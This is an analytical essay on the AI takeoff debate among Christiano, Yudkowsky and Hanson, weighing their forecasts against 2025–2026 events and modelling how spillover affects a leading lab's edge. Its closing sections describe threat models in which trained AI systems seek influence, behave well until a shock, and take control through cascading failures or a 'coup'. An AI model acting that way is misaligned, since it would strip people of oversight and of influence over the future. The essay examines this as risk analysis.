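Alexander found the comparison with a nuclear pile confusing, because a pile loses neutrons but nobody loses an improvement once they have found it. Any AI that can keep improving itself is therefore "critical" in some sense. He thought the closest equivalent to lost neutrons was probably that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. He imagined Elon Musk with a computer for a brain that he could edit. Musk might well become superintelligent eventually, but he would start at the pace of an ordinary human researcher, who can take years to make a breakthrough.

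### When AI overtakes human researchers

In his fuller answer, Christiano says he expects AI to become the main driver of AI progress when it can improve AI about as fast as people do. If people double AI's capabilities in a year, AI would become the main driver once it could also double them in about a year. He asked Yudkowsky why this would instead happen only once AI could double them in ten seconds.

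In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano suggests that once AI has doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take six months, the one after that three months, and so on, for a total of 12 months. Research would be 32 times faster after five of these doublings, and all the later ones would happen in the last 11 days. Growth would be continuous throughout, though physical limits would stop it at some point.

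Cotra asked how long an AI working alone would need to go from human level to far beyond it. Yudkowsky could imagine anything from two hours to a couple of years. Christiano ruled out two hours, because an AI that could do it in two years would come first. He guessed that the time needed halves about once a year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so at that rate the slower AI would have finished more than a decade before the faster one existed.

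Cotra gives the clearest summary of the disagreement in the transcripts. At first, no AI can complete the process alone, however long it has. Yudkowsky thinks the first AI that can will need very little time, while Christiano thinks it will need a lot and that the time needed will then fall.

Yudkowsky never really accepted these terms. He doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research, and asked what would go on the vertical axis of the graph. Christiano suggested the computing power needed to do a fixed task, which falls as algorithms improve. He also said he would expect an abrupt takeoff if people were unwilling or unable to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing.

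Christiano states the same position more bluntly in his 2022 list. He writes that "AI smart enough to improve itself" is "not a crucial threshold", because AI will do research much as people do and will gradually get better at it. By the time AI doubles the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up safety research. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that the world will probably become unrecognizable within years of AI having a large effect on it, with a real chance that this takes only months. He finds the speeds Yudkowsky expects much more plausible than the hard thresholds.

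### A sudden new kind of AI

In 2025, the researcher Steven Byrnes argued for a sudden takeoff that doesn't need self-improvement. He thinks large language models will never reach superintelligence, because they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain has. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with one brain design, specified by a small genome. He expects that once researchers find the equivalent algorithm, getting from its first impressive results to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of work. He guesses the algorithm could run, and even learn from scratch, on something like one gaming graphics card.

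Critics argued, much as Christiano does, that a worse version of the algorithm would come first, perhaps needing a thousand times more computing power than the brain does. People would run it in huge data centers and combine it with language models, and it would automate much of AI research well before anyone could fit a superintelligence on one card. Byrnes answered that early versions wouldn't do anything language models can't already do, so nobody would be impressed until the work was nearly finished.

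This is the best remaining case for an abrupt jump, because it doesn't depend on today's methods failing to improve smoothly. It does depend on AI going from impressive to superhuman very quickly, and the evidence for that is mostly a theory of how the brain works. Byrnes also used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that could stay unsolved for a long time and still have a simple answer. That was a fair example in 2025, but a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. If intelligence has an undiscovered simple core, existing AI will probably help find it, and the new kind of AI will arrive in a world that already has very capable systems.

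### The Olympiad forecast

Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for predictions that could be checked before the end of the world. The best one they found was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by the end of 2025. Christiano first put the probability at less than 4%. After looking through past IMO papers, he raised it to 8% for an AI built before the contest. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. Forecasters on the website Metaculus also gave about 8%, and their median date for a stricter version of the challenge was 2039.

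In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems for 35 points out of 42. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it should at least double a reader's odds that Yudkowsky's judgment is better than Christiano's. That is modest evidence. Christiano had calculated that if he said 4% and Yudkowsky said 12% on eight such questions, Yudkowsky would score better overall even if only one of the eight events happened.

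Two side forecasts went better for Christiano. He gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem in at least one International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. By his rule for choosing it, the hardest problem was problem 3 in 2024 and problem 6 in 2025, and the leading systems solved neither. He also gave an AI good enough for gold only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems.

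Progress toward gold wasn't especially abrupt either. DeepMind's systems had solved four problems in 2024 and finished one point short of gold. Christiano had also said that gold could come well before AI had a massive economic effect. He was wrong about when it would happen, but that doesn't show he was wrong about continuity.

### Revenue from coding tools

In 2021, Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would quickly reach some starting revenue below $10 million a year and then double it every year. Even if revenue had started at the full $10 million in 2021, it would have reached $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue six months after its public release. That one product was already earning at more than six times the 2025 figure.

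Yudkowsky gave no competing figure. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. He deserves some credit, though, for saying that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose something lightly regulated, like Codex.

This was a jump if one counts only Claude Code's revenue, which rose quickly from nothing, but less clearly so if one counts the whole market, which GitHub Copilot and Cursor had been building for years. Going from $10 million to $1 billion in four years means slightly more than tripling each year. Christiano's rate was clearly too low, but his picture of bad coding assistants followed by steadily better ones has held up well.

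### AI research in 2026

Christiano made a more important forecast in 2022. He expected that by the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, similar systems would already be worth at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year to other fields. His median estimate was about $1 trillion.

It is hard to say whether AI has reached that point. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly its base models predict unseen text, here OpenAI's own code. The evaluator METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. But this is one measure at one company, and more computing power or a few good human ideas could explain part of the speedup.

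Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested research judgment more directly in *TasteVal*. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task by any of 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But choosing experiments is only part of research, so a 2.3-fold gain there doesn't mean the whole field moves 2.3 times faster.

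In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Some of that comes from AI research and coding, which Christiano's figure excludes, but customers usually get more value than they pay for, and other companies sell AI too. It is therefore plausible that AI produces hundreds of billions of dollars of value outside those two uses, though $1 trillion seems unlikely. If AI has already doubled the pace of research, Christiano's lower figure may be about right and his median too high. If it hasn't, it is too early to judge the forecast.

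A sharp acceleration doesn't by itself favor Yudkowsky, because Christiano also expected progress to speed up fairly suddenly once AI's contribution caught up with people's. But Christiano predicted that AI would first become useful for research over several years, in a world that still worked more or less normally, and this has happened. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. AI doesn't yet do all of it, so he isn't refuted, but research has already been partly automated for longer than his more abrupt scenarios allow.

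Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said that if AI clearly caused such growth, it would look like Christiano's prophecy starting to come true. This hasn't happened, as world output is growing at about 3% a year. Yudkowsky had no equally clear sign to offer for his own view, because the event that would prove him right would also end the world.

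## Where Christiano agrees with Hanson and where he does not

Christiano and Hanson reject Yudkowsky's scenario for overlapping reasons. The overlap is clearest in a 2022 comment by Christiano about recursive self-improvement. He treats "making AI better" as one human activity among many, so he expects AI to become superhuman at it at roughly the same time as at other things, with a lot of variation between tasks. He guessed, using numbers he admitted were made up, that AI would overtake people at 15 to 60% of tasks before it overtook them at AI research.

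Christiano expects that by then AI research will be a very large part of the economy, but other work will matter too. He expects firms to share improvements much as they share AI research now, which is essentially Hanson's premise about spillover. He contrasted this with a view he attributed to MIRI, in which a self-improving system's discoveries are so unlike ordinary research that other labs can't use them. He wrote that his own approach puts a "very low probability on takeoff over weeks or by a small team".

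Christiano also defended Hanson against the charge that he had denied self-improvement. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines a world of *brain emulations*, computer copies of particular human brains. As Christiano recalls the book, stranger AI systems appear within a few years of the first emulations and can double their own productivity in a few weeks. So Hanson accepts that self-improvement will eventually happen, but he expects other upheavals first and doesn't expect the gains to stay in one place. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues replied that it matters a great deal which upheaval comes first, and that the world so far doesn't look much like the one Hanson described.

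### Route and date

When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were new, Hanson guessed in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that brain emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first. Christiano's 2022 forecast was mostly "stack more layers", along with better training data, architectures and ways of combining models into teams. He gave a 50% chance that a reasonable person would later credit these with most of the progress. Christiano has been right about the route to human-level AI so far, since nobody has emulated a human brain and GPT-3's successors are proving famous conjectures.

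Hanson's growth forecast doesn't depend on emulations, though. He argues that a typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build, so any machine that could replace the workers would let the economy double about that quickly.

The two men also disagree about when this will happen. Hanson gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't arrive within thirty years. In 2019 he had told AI Impacts that it was probably at least a century away. After ChatGPT appeared, Hanson's *AI risk again* (2023) still placed the economic transition sometime in "the next few centuries". In 2026 he described what current models offer as "massive amounts of mediocre intelligence", a remark quoted in *AI #170: Lack of Executive Order* (2026). These statements show little sign that he has revised his view.

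In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano gave a 5 to 10% chance that AI would make people roughly twice as productive within ten years, a 25% chance within 20 and a 50% chance within 40. His median was therefore around 2061, almost 90 years before Hanson's. Given how much AI could already do by late 2026, even Christiano's median now looks late.

Hanson distrusts impressive demos because one misled him. In 1983 he left graduate school in physics to work on AI because he thought machines were close to matching people. He now prefers to look at how much the world pays for AI's work compared with people's. He said this share had long been very low and was rising very slowly.

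It's a sensible test, but it no longer clearly supports him. Todd's figure of $100 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic is still about a thousandth of world output, but that share is no longer rising slowly. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualized rate of 8,400%.

### Pace and method

Christiano told Filan that it would probably take one to five years to go from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labor obsolete. He reasons that the cost of doing a given piece of AI work halves in roughly a year. This has little effect while AI does little of the world's work, but once AI does as much as people do, doubling the amount of AI is a bit like doubling the number of people.

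Hanson expects a transition of about a decade, and thinks another, to an even faster mode of growth, might follow within a year or two. Christiano's forecast is shorter, at one to five years, but it could fit inside Hanson's decade because he starts counting when AI has already doubled productivity. Hanson counts the whole change from an economy that doubles every 15 years to one that doubles every few months.

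They reach these forecasts differently. Hanson starts from history and asks anyone who expects an exception to justify it. He told Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, "you got to overcome my prior here".

Hanson also argued that people already put their money where improvements are cheapest, so an extra dollar should earn about the same return everywhere. An explosion would therefore need a much easier way of doing something very important that everyone else had missed. Christiano makes nearly the same point about easy improvements to very valuable AI.

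But Christiano also extrapolates from measured progress in AI, so his view is more sensitive to recent events than Hanson's. A few years of rapid progress can shift a trend a lot but hardly change a base rate drawn from thousands of years. Hanson's method is better suited to asking whether one firm will take over everything, since history contains many firms. It is much less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because that has never happened before.

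### Smooth progress can still be local

Christiano's basic argument doesn't settle who will own the weaker AI that comes first. He expects the most powerful systems to come from large labs, and much of the profit to go to firms that train large models or build the computers to run them. He has also said that a 12-month lead might be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. Hanson's argument is about a venture that starts out tiny compared with the world economy, so it also doesn't rule out a takeover by a firm that is already enormous.

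A simple model shows why smooth growth isn't enough to keep a race close. Suppose two AI projects start with sizes of 1 and 0.8, and each grows at a rate equal to the square of its size. At time t, the leader's size is 1/(1 − t) and the follower's is 1/(1.25 − t). Neither curve jumps before t = 1, but the leader goes from 1.25 times the follower's size at the start to 3.5 times at t = 0.9 and 26 times at t = 0.99.

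Now suppose each project can use everything the other discovers, so that both grow at the same percentage rate, set by their combined size. The leader then stays 1.25 times as large as the other project.

With partial spillover, each project's growth rate is its own size plus some share of the other's:

| Share of the other's progress that each can use | Leader's edge after growing 10-fold | Leader's edge after growing 100-fold |
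|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5-fold | 26-fold |
| Half | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 90% | 1.29-fold | 1.33-fold |
| All | 1.25-fold | 1.25-fold |

In this model, only spillover keeps the race close, and even a half share of it has most of that effect. Christiano therefore needs Hanson's premise about spillover to conclude that many firms and countries would share in a continuous takeoff. The model's assumption that discoveries spread instantly favors that premise.

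### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model assumed continuous progress, later asked whether the leading country in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. He imagines two countries on the same accelerating path, with one economy 50% larger than the other. At 3% growth, the larger one is 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead once economies double every two years, its lead is seven doublings, which makes it 128 times larger.

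Trade makes this harder. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the rest of the world if the other countries trade with one another, so Davidson thinks a country or bloc needs more than half. The United States has about 25%. He notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and calculates that a similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

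No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson thinks a leader might accept that, because a few bad months or years matter less when growth is extremely fast. He finds Hanson's point about spillover much harder to answer. Other countries could buy the leader's products, take them apart and train their own AI on the outputs of the leader's AI. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell to manufacturers in, say, Germany, which have the factories and workers that AI lacks. Davidson concludes that a country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

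Daniel Kokotajlo thought this made it sound too hard. He argued that people copy technology at human speed. If AI speeds up the leader's progress a hundredfold, rivals without comparable AI may still need months to copy a product, which will be obsolete by then. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying as well as inventing. They partly resolved the disagreement when they noticed that Davidson had assumed both sides had similarly capable AI. Davidson granted that a six-month lead during a very fast software explosion could be too much to overcome, but thought that laggards might catch up afterwards if factories and robots took many more years to multiply. Kokotajlo expects the two stages to overlap.

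A single company would face a harder race, because it would first need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which Davidson puts at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up would have to double its capital every month. Davidson originally bet against this because he estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, but he later decided that a preceding software explosion made it more plausible. He left out military intervention. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano argues that governments would respond strongly to any developer they suspected of trying to take over the world, and that Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to do so covertly.

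### Leads and spillover in 2026

No AI company seems to be far ahead of all the others. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on November 23, 2026. This conjecture in theoretical computer science had been open since the late 1970s. The timing suggests that the two companies are close, but the gap between the discoveries may have been longer than the gap between the releases, because a company with a finished proof has a strong reason to publish it when a rival does.

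Models whose weights anyone can download are some months behind the best closed ones. The Rundown AI (2026) reports in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Amazon's new open model passed 65% of the tasks on the company's coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. That is a lot of spillover by the standards of most industries. Whether a gap of some months stays harmless depends on how fast the leading models improve.

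The publicly visible gap may also understate the real one. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Hanson objects that secrecy costs a firm revenue, but a lab might accept that loss for the sake of safety, and its rivals then couldn't learn from the model's outputs. Still, two companies holding back strong models is different from one company pulling ahead.

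Christiano has been too confident about competition before. In 2021 he forecast that Nvidia's lead in AI chips would erode. Five years later, the company earned $65.3 billion in one quarter on revenue of $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A firm with close competitors rarely keeps 56% of its revenue as profit. But Nvidia makes that money by selling chips to many rival AI developers, so its lead has helped keep AI development competitive.

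### Losing control without a local explosion

Hanson wrote in 2017 that society as a whole had two main reasons to worry about AI risk: a local explosion, or a wish to keep all future generations under tight control. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) offers another reason. It describes a world where many firms and governments use AI, and people lose control even though no single project races ahead.

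The scenario starts with goals that are easy to measure. A police force can use AI to reduce reported crime, which is easier than preventing crime, and a company can raise its profits by manipulating its customers. People get richer for a while, but human intentions have less and less influence on what happens. Training may also produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. These would score well in training, because good performance gains them influence.

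Such systems would behave well until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock made recovery impossible. A few would fail, and the disruption would cause others to fail in a cascade. The catastrophe could therefore be sudden even if the systems' abilities had grown gradually, and *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* likewise gives a good chance that it would look like an abrupt "coup".

Hanson replied within weeks in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He read Christiano as predicting an extreme case of the principal-agent problem. An agent works for someone else, the principal, who can't see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can use this to earn extra income, called an *agency rent*. Hanson argued that these rents should grow roughly in line with the value of the work, and that economists usually find modest rents even when they assume perfectly rational agents. He suggested,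 for example, that a twelve-year-old king isn't obviously worse off with smarter advisers.

Christiano's answer appears in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), which Davidson co-wrote. He doesn't expect unusually large rents, but he thinks ordinary rents could gradually make AI systems rich. The harm would come later, through conflict or through humans' shrinking share of influence over the future. He compared this to China's rise, which he said makes Americans better off in absolute terms as long as there is no conflict. Hanson told AI Impacts that he was "kind of baffled" because he had thought agency failure was the whole point. He also said that any large social change can redistribute wealth.

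Hanson's reading was reasonable given how Christiano first put his argument, as the 2020 essay acknowledges. But Christiano has the stronger argument. Economists have studied how much rent agents can extract, but that work doesn't settle what very capable agents would do with it. The essay identifies only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent, and most of the models assume enforceable contracts. It does offer one consideration in Hanson's favor, which is that AI systems are easy to copy, so competition between them might keep rents low.

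In *AI risk again*, Hanson accepts that controlling AI might cost two or four times as much as controlling today's organizations. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but he thinks humans would do fine as long as each venture was a small part of the world. That conclusion holds only if the failures are mostly independent. Suppose each of 1,000 ventures has a 1% chance of a coup in a given year. If the risks are independent, about ten ventures fail each year and the rest carry on. If all 1,000 use similar AI and fail together, the chance of losing everything is 1% each year, or about 40% over 50 years.

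Christiano's scenario is about failures of the second kind. Spillover makes it hard for one project to outgrow the rest, but it may also make these failures more likely, because firms that copy one another's designs also copy their faults.

Hanson also expects a decade-long transition to leave plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal such faults. Christiano is less hopeful. He thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving the underlying problem, so they will have less reason to solve it in time.

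They also disagree about how much control humans should want to keep. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, Hanson compares the fear of AI changing society to fears about immigrants or about giving the young too much freedom. He thinks permanent control over later generations is very hard to achieve and not obviously worth having.

Christiano doesn't ask for permanent control either. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said he wanted to leave the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as humans were when building them. He thought that unaligned AI was "probably not that bad". Two years later he told Filan that humanity would lose close to 100% of its potential if alignment failed completely, and that the risk of failure made the future 10 to 20% worse in expectation. He accepts that AI systems will eventually run most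 of civilization, but he thinks people will get very few chances to choose those systems' goals.
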